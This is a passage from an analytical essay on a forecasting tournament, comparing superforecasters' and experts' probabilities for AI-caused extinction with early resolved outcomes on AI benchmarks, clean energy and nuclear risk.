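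Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. Different AI timelines explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

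Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict others' answers, so it doesn't settle who is right about AI. The people who scored best tended to give lower risks. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of five. But the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting each other, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

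The outcome will not settle the disagreement either, unless AI causes human extinction. If the two groups start out equally credible and humanity survives AI until 2100, the probability that the superforecasters had the better estimate rises from 50% to 50.7%. If the superforecasters are right, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of their 0.38% over the other group's 3% would take about 160 independent trials, and there will be only one.

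The disagreement had little effect on priorities. When participants divided extra money or researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only once, when they divided a total budget of $50 billion in the survey after the tournament. This gives some support to Taleb's doubt that a more accurate probability would change decisions, but the spending was hypothetical.

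The tournament's forecasts for disasters short of extinction are more useful for adjusting an AI timeline than its extinction forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. If such a war always derailed AI, accounting for this risk would lower a 50% forecast for 2050 to 49.1%. If the true chance of war were five times as high, the forecast would fall to 45.4%. But nearly all the wars that could close Taiwan's chip factories would kill fewer people than the question required.

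### What the first outcomes showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more severely. These are the median probabilities that they had given to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks, and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025:

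| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities at odds of about 65 to 1. But they all depend on the same advance in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Treated as a single typical question, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. An event happening after a 2.3% forecast also doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 attempts.

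Although some other forecasts underestimated technological progress, both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

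Shorter-range forecasts of AI have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in a later exercise were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills.

Over all 38 questions in the institute's check, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

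The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and partly because other quantities continued their trends. As with the Taiwan forecasts, a rule that never predicts a war will look very accurate over a few years without one.

The institute also found that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their views on long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Someone choosing between 0.38% and 3% for the probability of human extinction from AI therefore can't decide by following the people with the best short-run record. The test may have missed a modest relationship, because participants were similarly accurate and, with only 38 questions, luck could have affected their scores a lot.

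The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.
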